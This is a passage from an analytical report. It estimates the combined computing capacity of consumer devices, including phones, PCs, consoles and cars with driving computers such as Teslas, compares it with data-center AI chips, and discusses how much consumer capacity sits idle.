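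The number of PCs is also an assumption. If around 250 million are sold each year and each lasts six years, 1.5 billion are in use. This includes office computers, which companies own but which have the same chips as home computers. If around 50 million gaming GPUs are sold each year and each is kept for five years, 250 million are in use.

Two regular surveys are relevant to the gaming figure, but neither gives the installed base directly. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, surveys its users' hardware every month. Its survey gives the share of users with each graphics card, but not how many of those cards exist, and is of little use for estimating computers in offices and schools. Jon Peddie Research counts graphics chips shipped to PC makers and shops. Estimating how many cards are in use from these shipments requires guessing a card's average life, even when the two sources are combined.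 Some buyers also put gaming cards in workstations or cryptocurrency mines.

Gaming cards have a further advantage at 8 bits because Nvidia's RTX cards contain matrix circuits like those in its data-center chips. The RTX 3060 does about 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second (TOPS) without the sparsity shortcut. Older GTX cards lack these circuits and may do 10 or 20 TOPS. If two thirds of gaming GPUs average 110 TOPS and the rest average 20, the overall average is 80.

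Most other PCs have no NPU. The newest laptops have one, and some reach 40 TOPS or more, but they will take years to replace the existing stock. If 125 million PCs have NPUs of about 40 TOPS and the remaining 1,125 million deliver 3 TOPS each on their integrated graphics, the average is between 6 and 7 TOPS, and the central value used here is 6.

With these inputs, one PC in six has a gaming GPU, and these GPUs supply 67% of all PCs' 32-bit capacity and 73% of their 8-bit capacity. The shares are similar if all the PC inputs are set to their low values, or all to their high values. They would fall to about 24% only if the inputs for gaming GPUs were all low and those for integrated GPUs were all high.

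Xue and colleagues tested how phones and laptops perform in practice by training OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million parameters. Training ran for 100 steps of 16 passages each, with 512 tokens per passage. A phone with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888, a flagship chip of 2021, took 3,510 seconds. An Apple laptop with an M2 Pro chip took 480 seconds, and a computer with an Nvidia A5000 workstation card took 250.

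Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the job took roughly 6 × 125 million × 819,200, or 6.1 × 10^14 FLOP. The phone therefore ran at about 0.17 trillion FLOP/s, the laptop at 1.3 trillion and the card at 2.5 trillion. Xue and colleagues write that the phone and laptop were 2 to 10 times slower than the card, but by their timings the phone was 14 times slower.

The test probably overstates how fast the smaller devices are relative to the A5000. The A5000's 32-bit rating is 27.8 trillion FLOP/s, so it ran at less than a tenth of its peak, most likely because the job was too small to use the card fully. A larger model would make better use of the card but wouldn't fit on the phone.

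The paper also compares an H100 with an Apple laptop and finds the H100 only five times as fast, with 267 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s against the laptop's 53 trillion. But the laptop figure is for the M2 Ultra, which Apple sells only in desktops, and the H100's dense 16-bit rating is about 990 trillion. That makes the H100 about 19 times as fast as the M2 Ultra, and the ratio would be larger for an actual laptop.

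AI Impacts' earlier estimate for all the world's GPUs, 3,950 exaFLOP/s in early 2023, is a rough check on the PC total. AI Impacts noted in December 2024 that this figure probably reflects maximum rather than typical speeds, so it is comparable with the rated capacity counted here. PCs and consoles come to about 5,000 exaFLOP/s in this count, which is a plausible increase over nearly four years if AI Impacts' market data missed most phones. If the data included phones, one of the two estimates is substantially wrong, because phones add another 6,500 exaFLOP/s to this count.

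### Game consoles

Console speeds are easy to calculate because every console of a given model has the same chip. The PlayStation 5's GPU has 2,304 arithmetic units, each doing two operations per cycle at up to 2.23 GHz, which gives 10.3 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s. By the same calculation, the Xbox Series X reaches 12.2 trillion and the cheaper Series S 4.0 trillion. When connected to a television, Nintendo's original Switch reaches 0.39 trillion and the Switch 2 about 3.1 trillion.

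The number of consoles still in use is harder to estimate. Sony and Nintendo publish sales but not retirements, and Microsoft no longer publishes Xbox sales. The central values are based on assumed totals of 90 million PlayStation 5s, 30 million Xbox Series consoles averaging 7 trillion FLOP/s each, 100 million original Switches and 25 million Switch 2s. Nintendo has sold more than 150 million original Switches, so the total used here implies that about a third have broken or are no longer used.

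PlayStation 5s supply 930 of the consoles' 1,250 exaFLOP/s. The original Switches supply only 39, so the total barely depends on how many have been thrown away. The count leaves out the PlayStation 4 and Xbox One, but even 60 million of them would add only about 100 exaFLOP/s, less than 1% of the consumer total.

The consoles' 8-bit speed is less certain. A GPU designed for games may do 8-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 32-bit, twice as fast or no faster. Microsoft says that the Xbox Series X reaches 49 TOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, four times its 32-bit speed. The central estimate assumes that the PlayStation 5 is only twice as fast at 8-bit as at 32-bit. The resulting estimate for all consoles together is 3,400 exa-operations per second, with a range of 1,500 to 6,300.

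### Vehicles

Nearly every modern car contains dozens of processors, but most are small controllers for things like brakes and windows. Only cars with a large driving computer, which processes video from several cameras at once, add much computing capacity. Even these cars add less than 1% to the consumer total for 32-bit arithmetic, because their neural processors work mostly on 8-bit integers.

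Tesla has the best-documented fleet. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives 9.7 million cumulative deliveries by the end of June. Tesla delivered another 486,532 cars in the third quarter, according to a Tencent report on its results (苏, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, 2026), which brings the total to about 10.2 million.

Most Teslas are still on the road. Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) estimates that 3.5 million cars have older computers, or 40% of all Teslas in use. That implies 8.75 million in use in April, about 95% of the 9.2 million delivered by the end of March. The same share of 10.2 million is 9.7 million.

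Those cars have two main kinds of computer. Quartz (2026) reports that Tesla fitted Hardware 3 from 2019 to early 2023, and that CEO Elon Musk put the number of cars with it at about 4 million. Nearly all newer cars have Hardware 4, also called AI4. If 4 million of the cars in use have Hardware 3 and about 200,000 are older, the remaining 5.5 million have AI4.

SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, calculates 121.65 TOPS for each AI4 chip, and every AI4 computer has two, for 243 TOPS per car. Tesla gave a figure of 144 TOPS for Hardware 3 at its introduction. With 5.5 million AI4 cars and 4 million Hardware 3 cars, the fleet's total is about 1,900 exa-operations per second, or just under a million H100e. Using Axios's figure of 3.5 million older cars instead of Musk's 4 million raises the total to only about 2,000, because more of the fleet then has AI4.

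The figure of 243 TOPS for AI4 is probably right, although TrendForce's *Musk* (2025) seems to contradict it. TrendForce reports 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS for Tesla's next chip, AI5, and calls this five times AI4, which would put AI4 at 400 to 500 TOPS. But according to Alvarez (2026), *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip*, AI5 has 8 to 10 times AI4's raw speed, while Musk's factor of five refers to "useful compute" and compares one AI5 with a pair of AI4 chips. The higher figure for AI4 therefore comes from dividing a raw speed by a ratio of useful speeds. Multiplying 243 TOPS by 8 to 10 gives 1,900 to 2,400, close to the rating TrendForce reports for AI5.

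The two generations of Tesla computer differ more in memory speed than in arithmetic speed. According to Electrek (2026), AI4 reads memory at about 384 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and Hardware 3 at 48. Nvidia's two main driving chips, Orin and Thor, read at about 205 and 273 GB/s. SemiAnalysis puts AI4 at 224 GB/s, only 3.3 times as fast as Hardware 3, which would put the older computer at 68. By either account, Hardware 3 reads memory more slowly than an iPhone 17 Pro, which reads at 77 GB/s. The roughly 4 million Teslas with Hardware 3 are therefore no better than phones for generating text with a language model.

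The other large fleets are mostly Chinese. Nio, Xpeng and Li Auto have built many cars with Nvidia's Orin chip, some with two or four per car, and Huawei and Horizon Robotics supply their own driving computers. The central value is based on 6 million such cars averaging 250 TOPS, which together would add 1,500 exa-operations per second, a little less than Tesla's fleet. Nvidia rates Orin at 254 TOPS, but this figure appears to include the sparsity shortcut, in which case one Orin's dense speed is lower.

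All cars with large driving computers therefore perform about 3,400 exa-operations per second together, less than 4% of the consumer total. Each of these cars has about 27 times the average phone's 8-bit speed, but there are more than 400 phones for every such car.

### Musk's 100-gigawatt fleet

On Tesla's quarterly earnings call in October 2025, Musk proposed using this capacity for other work. He was discussing AI5, which he described as up to 40 times faster than AI4 on some measures, and wondered whether it would be too much intelligence for a car. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says idling Tesla cars could create massive 100-million-vehicle strong computer*, he said that if the cars were "bored", they could form "a giant distributed inference fleet". With 100 million cars and a kilowatt of inference capability in each, Tesla would have 100 gigawatts, and the cars would already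 provide the cooling and power conversion. PC Gamer's fuller quotation shows that he meant a fleet "at some point" in the future, and only cars that weren't being driven.

The multiplication is right, but the result measures electricity use rather than computing speed. At 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS and Alvarez's estimate of up to 800 watts under heavy load, AI5 does 2.5 to 3.1 TOPS per watt. At that efficiency, a kilowatt would support 2,500 to 3,100 TOPS, or 1.3 to 1.6 H100e. A hundred million cars using a kilowatt each would have a rated capacity of roughly 130 to 160 million H100e, about three times the central estimate for all consumer devices today.

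The existing fleet is much smaller by every measure. The label on the AI4 housing gives 16 volts and 10 amps, according to SemiAnalysis, or 160 watts. At that draw, 5.5 million AI4 cars would use 0.9 gigawatts, less than 1% of Musk's figure. Their rated speed is about 680,000 H100e, or roughly half a percent of what his fleet would have. (It is still a substantial amount of hardware for one company. The Q2 update lists Tesla's two AI training clusters in Texas at over 90 and over 115 megawatts, so the cars' computers would draw about four times as much power as both clusters.)

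Tesla delivered 1.74 million cars in the four quarters to September 2026. At that rate, it would need more than 50 years to deliver the 90 million more required to reach 100 million. On the same October call, Musk said an annual rate of 3 million should be achievable within 24 months. If cars last 20 years, steady sales of 3 million a year would sustain a fleet of only 60 million, and a fleet of 100 million would require sales of 5 million a year. The factory capacities listed in Su's Tencent report add up to about 2.5 million cars a year.

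The AI5 chip is also late. In June 2024, Musk expected it in cars in the second half of 2025, according to Electrek. Tesla finished the design, the step before manufacturing, in April 2026. By July, Musk said volume production would "hopefully" start later in 2027 (Electrek, 2026). TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip* reports him saying that the chips would go first to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and to supercomputer clusters, not to cars.

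Fitting new computers to old cars would add capacity faster. Musk told investors in July that upgrading cars with computers older than AI4 would "make sense", perhaps directly to AI5, but he gave no date or cost. If Tesla fitted AI5 to all 4 million Hardware 3 cars, they would gain about 9,000 exa-operations per second, more than twice the capacity of all the driving computers now on the road.

#### What a kilowatt does to a parked car

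A computer drawing one kilowatt would empty a 75-kilowatt-hour car battery, about the size in a long-range Model Y, in 75 hours, or about three days. Running it for ten hours overnight would use 10 kilowatt-hours, or 13% of the charge. At 0.17 kilowatt-hours per kilometer, that is enough to drive about 60 kilometers. Cooling pumps and fans would use more.

At AI5's estimated 800 watts, the battery would last about four days. At AI4's 160 watts, it would last nearly 20 days, and a night of computing would use only 2% of the charge. An existing Tesla could do some computing while unplugged without much inconveniencing its owner, but a car drawing Musk's kilowatt would mostly need to be plugged in.

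A plugged-in car can run its computer without draining the battery. A 7-kilowatt home charger can supply one kilowatt for the computer and still charge the car overnight. Electricity is then the main cost. Running the computer at one kilowatt all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, about 2.6 times the roughly 3,400 needed to drive 20,000 kilometers. Tom's Hardware expected owners to object to paying for the power and to the extra heat stress on their cars' computers unless they got something in return.

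The cars would draw on the same grid as data centers, as a reader pointed out under Tom's Hardware's article. Spreading the 100-gigawatt load across them avoids the need for one enormous connection, which is the strongest part of the idea, but it doesn't reduce the electricity the chips need.

Using parked Teslas for computing also conflicts with the company's plans for robotaxis, because a car that carries passengers for much of the day spends less time parked. Owners would have to compare the income from computing with the income from rides, and the cars with the newest computers would also be the best suited to driving themselves.

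#### What Tesla did next

Tesla returned to the idea in March 2026, when Musk announced Digital Optimus, a joint project with his AI company xAI to build an agent that operates a computer through its screen, as an office worker does. Asianet Newsable quotes him saying that it works in all AI4 cars, "so your car can do office work for you when not driving". The next day Tesla posted that its cars would become mobile compute nodes, according to Basenor's *Tesla Vehicles to Become Mobile Compute Nodes* (2026).

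Basenor sells Tesla accessories, and its technical figures may be unreliable. It repeats the 100-gigawatt figure but also says AI5 draws under 50 watts. If that were true, 100 million cars would draw less than 5 gigawatts.

Digital Optimus would give the car a smaller role than Musk's original proposal did. On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, he said the type of computer used in the car would watch and control a screen in real time, while a larger model, xAI's Grok, would assign it tasks (Tesla, 2026). A parked car would therefore do a small part of a job, and a data center would do the rest.

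On the same call, Musk described another way to distribute computing. Tesla is designing "Megapods", large boxes that each contain many AI4 computers paired with ordinary processors, and could install them at its Supercharger stations, where it has about 7 gigawatts of power. That could run about 44 million AI4 computers at 160 watts each, eight times as many as there are in cars, though the stations also need power to charge cars. Megapods avoid most of the difficulties of using parked cars, since they don't drive away, drain an owner's battery or depend on home internet connections. They wouldn't count toward the consumer total, however, because they aren't consumer devices.

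Teslarati reported a target of about September 2026 for bringing Digital Optimus to parked cars. It is unclear whether Tesla met it. The nearest thing in 苏's account of the third-quarter results is that the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, now has access to Grok, and that Tesla hopes people will use its vehicles for work and entertainment as well as transport. Running an assistant for the person in the car is very different from renting out the car's computer to strangers.

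### The total

Phones supply 56% of the central 8-bit total. Gaming PCs supply another 22%, although fewer than 3% of the devices are gaming PCs. The total, 93,000 exa-operations per second, is about nine times DeLong's guess for all the world's computers. At 16 bits, most consumer GPUs run at up to twice their 32-bit speed. If all of them ran twice as fast, the 16-bit total would be about 25,000 exaFLOP/s, or 25 million H100e. Measured in H100e, the 8-bit total is nearly twice as high, mainly because it includes phones' NPUs.

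The lowest and highest totals would require every input to be wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely. If errors for phones and tablets are correlated but those for the other classes are independent, a more reasonable 8-bit range is 48,000 to 171,000 exa-operations per second, or 24 to 86 million H100e.

The speed of the average phone's NPU contributes most to this range. Raising it from 3 to 15 TOPS, with everything else fixed, increases the 8-bit total from 60,000 to 138,000. Varying the number of phones changes the total only from 81,000 to 101,000, and varying the number of gaming GPUs changes it only from 85,000 to 105,000. A good survey of the chips in the world's cheaper phones would therefore improve the estimate more than a better count of any device.

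| Device class | 32-bit exaFLOP/s (low / central / high) | 8-bit exa-operations per second (low / central / high) | Central 8-bit total in H100e (millions) | Most important unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 3,000 / 6,500 / 10,500 | 15,000 / 52,000 / 112,500 | 26.3 | NPU speed of ordinary Android phones |
| Tablets | 300 / 800 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 6,400 / 16,500 | 3.2 | NPU speed |
| PCs with integrated graphics | 500 / 1,250 / 2,900 | 3,200 / 7,500 / 19,200 | 3.8 | Share with an NPU |
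| PCs with gaming GPUs | 900 / 2,500 / 5,600 | 6,000 / 20,000 / 52,000 | 10.1 | Number in use and share with matrix circuits |
| Consoles | 1,000 / 1,250 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,400 / 6,300 | 1.7 | 8-bit speed of the PlayStation 5 |
| Vehicles | 15 / 35 / 85 | 2,400 / 3,400 / 5,900 | 1.7 | Number of Chinese cars with large computers |
| **Total** | **5,700 / 12,300 / 22,100** | **29,500 / 92,700 / 212,400** | **47** | **NPU speed of the average phone** |

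## Data-center capacity and how the two totals compare

By the end of 2026, chip makers will have sold AI chips with a combined rated capacity of about 50 million H100e, according to a projection from Epoch AI's count of chips sold through 2025. The central estimate for consumer devices is 47 million H100e at 8-bit precision, so the two stocks are about equal. The data-center stock will soon be larger, because it is growing about 2.5-fold a year and the consumer stock by perhaps 25%.

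### How Epoch AI counts chips

Chip makers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly divides their revenue by estimated prices. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes this calculation for Nvidia, whose chips make up over 60% of the total. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, which totaled $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services and divides the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls. For H100s and H200s sold in 2024, it assumes a price of $25,000 to $32,000.

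Sales figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on the result. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the model's Blackwell figure is about 1.2 million H100e lower than Huang's, while its Hopper figure is 0.3 million higher. The net shortfall is around 5% of the world total at that date.

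Google designs its own TPUs and buys them from the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of it to TPUs. Epoch estimates the price of each TPU model by adding Broadcom's profit margin to an estimate of what the chip costs to make. For the newest model, the TPUv7, this gives about $12,000, while outside analysts' figures run from $8,000 to $13,000.

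The largest known mistake is in Epoch AI's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which put the number at 2.5 million, partly from the size of the company's data centers. Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million. But a Trainium2 is about two thirds as fast as an H100, so the error came to less than 5% of the world total. Estimates for Huawei differ by a larger factor. For 2025 they range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, according to SemiAnalysis. Even the higher figure amounts to less than 3% of the world total.

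According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 from the median in either direction. Each interval covers one chip model in one quarter. The total is probably more accurate, since some of the errors cancel out and Huang's figures cover the largest part of it.

Besides gaming GPUs and car chips, the count omits chips from small makers of AI chips such as Groq and Cerebras, Nvidia's lower-grade L40, and nearly everything sold before 2022. It also omits ordinary server processors, but even 100 million servers, each performing 3 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s and running four times as fast at 8 bits, would add only about 1% to the AI chips' 8-bit total for 2026. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, which inflates the count.

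### The stock in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, estimated the stock at more than 15 million H100e. Four months later, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that chips sold by the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100e. Some of these chips weren't running yet. If chips start running one quarter after their sale, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of the year, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. But Nvidia can record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, so the delay between sale and operation is uncertain.

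Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales and found growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Much of this came from the rush to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI has since found that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is weak and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

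Extending the older trend would therefore give too high a figure for 2026, 66 million H100e. The more recent data point to about 50 million:

- Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. Applied to 20 million, this gives 52 million by the end of 2026.
- Buyers took about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales then grew at 2.5 times a year, 2026 would add 29 million, for a total of 49 million.
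- In May 2026, Epoch AI thought spending plans pointed to growth of two to three times a year, which would give 40 to 60 million.

TPU sales are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter. By the second method above, all makers sold about 8 million H100e that quarter, so TPUs would have been about 25% of the total.

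Assuming the same delays as before, 31 to 39 million of the 50 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026. This affects the comparison because the consumer total counts devices in use, while the data-center total counts chips sold.

The chips in the January 2026 release would draw over 10 gigawatts at full power. Epoch AI says a data center typically uses about twice as much power as its chips alone, which brings the total to more than 20 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, with 1.9 gigawatts of data-center power. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, which suggests that newer equipment is somewhat more efficient. At that rate, the whole 2026 stock would need about 55 gigawatts once installed.

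### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the total. At 8 TOPS each, 1.2 billion average phones would match Google's rated capacity.

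The companies that own the chips often rent them to others, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five developers with the most computing capacity at the end of 2025 are 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These estimates total 6.1 million, or 38% of the capacity then running if chips took one quarter to install. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are especially rough, because it is unclear how much of their parent companies' hardware goes to other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

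Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI used customs records and Chinese production to estimate that about 10% of the capacity sold since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States. The two figures for China measure ownership and location, respectively.

### Both totals at the same precision

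The table compares the consumer total with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and the 50 million projected for the end of 2026. Speeds are in exa-operations per second.

| Precision | AI chips, end of 2025 | AI chips, end of 2026 | Consumer devices, late 2026 (low / central / high) | AI chips ÷ consumer devices, 2026 (central) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1,300 | 3,400 | 5,700 / 12,300 / 22,100 | 0.3 |
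| 16-bit | 19,800 | 49,500 | 11,400 / 24,600 / 44,200 | 2.0 |
| 8-bit | 39,600 | 99,000 | 29,500 / 92,700 / 212,400 | 1.1 |

Consumer devices have much more total computing capacity than AI chips at 32 bits, less at 16, and almost the same at 8. The 32-bit figures for AI chips are probably too high, because they are based on an H100's 67 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s for every H100e. A Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits but hardly faster at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

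Comparing speeds at different precisions can put either total ahead. The 8-bit speed of consumer devices is 1.9 times the 16-bit speed of AI chips, so comparing the numbers that phone makers and data centers tend to advertise would put consumer devices ahead. Comparing the consumer devices' 32-bit speed with the AI chips' 8-bit speed puts data centers ahead by a factor of eight.

Even the 16-bit row understates consumer capacity. It includes the matrix circuits in AI chips, but the consumer figure is simply double the GPUs' 32-bit speed and leaves out NPUs and the matrix circuits in gaming cards. If every consumer processor ran 16-bit operations at half its 8-bit speed, the consumer total would be about 46,000 exaFLOP/s and the ratio would fall to 1.1. Many cheap phones probably can't do this, since their NPUs work mainly with integers. The true 16-bit ratio is therefore likely between 1.1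 and 2.

The 16-bit comparison is the most relevant for training. Training needs a wide range of values, which floating-point numbers handle better than integers, and phone makers design NPUs to run finished models. The 8-bit comparison is more suitable for running models, at least while they process a prompt. Memory speed usually matters more when they generate text. The 32-bit comparison, in which consumer devices do best, is relevant to almost no large AI models.

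The consumer count is the main source of uncertainty. At 8 bits, AI chips have 3.4 times the capacity of consumer devices if the low count is right, and less than half their capacity if the high count is right. At 16 bits, the ratio ranges from 4.3 to 1.1, so AI chips have more capacity under either count. Leaving out chips that aren't yet running lowers the central 8-bit ratio from 1.1 to between 0.7 and 0.8.

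### When data centers overtook consumer devices

Dating the crossover also requires a growth rate for consumer capacity, which nobody has measured directly. Shen and colleagues' figures suggest that the average new phone became 22% to 30% faster each year between 2020 and 2024, with the lower rate applying if their 2024 average is corrected for cheap phones. AI Impacts' figures imply growth of about 21% a year for the world's GPUs from 2007 to 2023. A rate of 25% is a reasonable middle value, though it could be too low for NPUs. Working back from 47 million H100e in late 2026 gives the following:

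| End of year | AI chips sold since 2022 (million H100e) | Consumer devices, 8-bit (million H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.01 |
| 2023 | 1.6 | 24 | 0.07 |
| 2024 | 6.9 | 30 | 0.23 |
| 2025 | 20 | 37 | 0.53 |
| 2026 | 50 | 47 | 1.07 |

The AI-chip figures up to 2024 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. They make early growth look faster than it was, because the count starts from zero in 2022 and leaves out most of the chips already in data centers. An earlier Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia, shows growth of about 2.3 times a year since 2019.

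On the central estimates, data centers overtook consumer devices in computing capacity in the last quarter of 2026. The assumed growth rate for consumer devices hardly affects this date, because the consumer total is for late 2026. Growth of 15% or 40% instead of 25% still puts the crossover in that quarter. The projection for AI chips matters more, since 60 million H100e would put the crossover in about September 2026 and 40 million would put it in spring 2027.

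The consumer count can move the date by years:

| Consumer count | Crossover at 8 bits | Crossover at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Spring 2025 | Early 2025 |
| Central | Late 2026 | End of 2025 |
| High | Early 2028 | Autumn 2026 |

The narrower and more likely range of 24 to 86 million H100e puts the 8-bit crossover between late 2025 and autumn 2027. Counting only chips already running delays the central estimate to spring or summer 2027.

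If both growth rates continue, the ratio will double every year. Data centers would then have about twice the rated capacity of consumer devices at the end of 2027 and four times at the end of 2028. Data-center growth is less certain than consumer-device growth. Epoch AI expected yearly spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and said rapid growth was not guaranteed after that. Still, consumer devices would regain the lead only if the data-center stock grew by less than 25% a year, or if phones and PCs improved much faster than they have so far.

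### Memory and energy

Consumer devices compare better on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second. The estimate appears to run to about the end of 2025, and the total has been growing 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach about 290 million terabytes per second by the end of 2026, or about 175 million if bandwidth grew only as fast as 8-bit arithmetic.

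No comparable figure exists for consumer devices, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose the average phone or tablet reads 25 gigabytes per second (about a third of what an iPhone 17 Pro can do), an ordinary PC 50, a console 230 and a gaming GPU 300. The central estimates of device numbers then give a total of about 380 million terabytes per second, or 1.3 to 2.2 times the total for AI chips. Almost half of it comes from phones and tablets.

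The gap in memory capacity is wider. If phones and tablets average 6 gigabytes each and PCs 12, together they hold about 60 billion gigabytes. The AI chips of 2026 hold about 4 billion, assuming each H100e has the 80 gigabytes of an H100. But consumer memory is split across devices with a few gigabytes each, and the operating system and apps use part of that.

Data-center chips also share memory and exchange data quickly, which speed ratings don't measure. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore combines arithmetic speed with memory and the links between chips. By this measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. So data centers are pulling ahead faster in running AI agents than the crossover table suggests.

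Energy efficiency varies greatly among consumer devices. Among data-center chips, an H100 does 2.8 TOPS per watt at 8 bits and a Blackwell B200 about 4.2, counting only the chip's own power. These figures are much lower when cooling and the data center's other equipment are included. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts xAI's data center Colossus at 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts. If all the chips were H100s, Colossus would do 1.3 TOPS per watt at 8 bits, or 0.66 trillion FLOP/s per watt at 16 bits.

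Tesla's AI4 computer does about 1.5 TOPS per watt at its labeled power, slightly better than Colossus as a whole. Phones may do better still. The Xiaomi 15's NPU reached 16 TOPS in Cai and colleagues' tests, which is 3.2 TOPS per watt assuming the phone drew 5 watts. Gaming machines are much less efficient. An RTX 3060 card does about 0.6 TOPS per watt, not counting the power used by the rest of the PC. A PlayStation 5 does only about 0.1, so it would use roughly 13 times as much electricity as Colossus for the same number of 8-bit operations.

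## How much consumer capacity sits idle

Rated totals assume that every device runs at its peak around the clock. Owners use very little of that capacity, but nobody else could use most of the rest, because the devices are off, asleep, on battery power or too hot. With owners' current habits, the world's consumer devices could supply an average of roughly 2.7 million H100e, about 6% of their rated 47 million. If owners also left their PCs and consoles on and their cars plugged in, the figure would be about 9 million, or 19%. Both estimates depend on several assumptions, because good data on availability are old or missing.

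### Four meanings of idle

The American environmental group NRDC (2022) estimates that inactive devices cost US households about $19 billion a year in electricity. The estimate covers devices that are off, on standby, asleep, or fully on but unused. Only unused devices that are on, plugged in and connected add to idle capacity.

An invented but fairly ordinary day shows how much the definition matters:

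| State | Laptop (hours) | Phone (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | 0 |
| Asleep, or on battery with the screen dark | 12 | 12.5 |
| On and in light use | 5 | 4.5 |
| On, unused, plugged in and connected | 1 | 7 |

The laptop goes unused for 19 hours a day and the phone for 19.5, so both are idle about 80% of the time. Even during use, a processor is mostly waiting for input. If it is busy for a tenth of the time in use, both devices are 98% idle. Counting only the hours in the last row, which are the only ones a project could use without changing anyone's habits, the laptop is idle 4% of the time and the phone 29%.

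Using the broadest definition, DeLong guesses that the world could do 20 times as much useful computing as it does now. He supposes that data centers and other busy systems do 80% of the useful work, which by his figures would leave all other computers about 99% idle. He concedes that most of the unused capacity is inaccessible because of batteries and security barriers.

### Measurements of PCs

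Some of the earliest detailed measurements come from the University of Wisconsin. *Sharing in a Privately Owned Workstation Environment* (Mutka, 1988) describes research by Mutka and Miron Livny on 11 workstations belonging to professors, programmers and graduate students. A program on each machine logged its state for five months from September 1986. It marked the machine as unavailable if the owner's programs were using more than 0.25% of the processor, or had done so in the previous five minutes. By this strict test, the machines were available 69% to 74% of the time, depending on the month, and about half the time on weekday afternoons. The availability of individual machines ranged from 29% to 90%.

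*Resource usage of Windows computer laboratories* (Domingues, Marques and Silva, 2005) sampled 169 classroom PCs every 15 minutes for 77 days. The processors were idle 97.9% of the time on average, yet the paper concludes that a given number of shared machines can do only about as much work as half that number of dedicated ones. This is presumably because the PCs were often off. The study collected 583,653 samples, 47% of the 1.25 million it would have collected if every PC had been on throughout. With processors 97.9% idle during that 47%, the idle capacity was about 46% of what the same PCs could supply if they were dedicated and always on, which is close to the paper's estimate of half.

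Anderson and Fedak's *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* has the largest sample. In February 2006 they analyzed 331,785 computers whose owners had volunteered them for SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. The volunteer software was running 81% of the time. While it ran, owners' settings let it compute 84% of the time, and when it computed, it got 90% of the processor. Together, these figures mean the software could use about 61% of the computers' total processor time. A job that needed a constant connection could have used about 51%, because the computers were online for only 83% of the time the software ran.

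Anderson and Fedak's own figure is 28%. They subtract the 8% of capacity that volunteers gave to other projects and then halve the rest, since SETI@home gave each task to two computers to catch errors. (Their conclusion gives a lower processing rate, equal to 18% of the hardware's speed, without explaining the difference.)

Even the 28% is too high for PCs in general. Only about one PC in a thousand took part in any volunteer project, and people who volunteer a computer are more likely to leave it on. Of these volunteers, 72% let the software run while they were using the computer.

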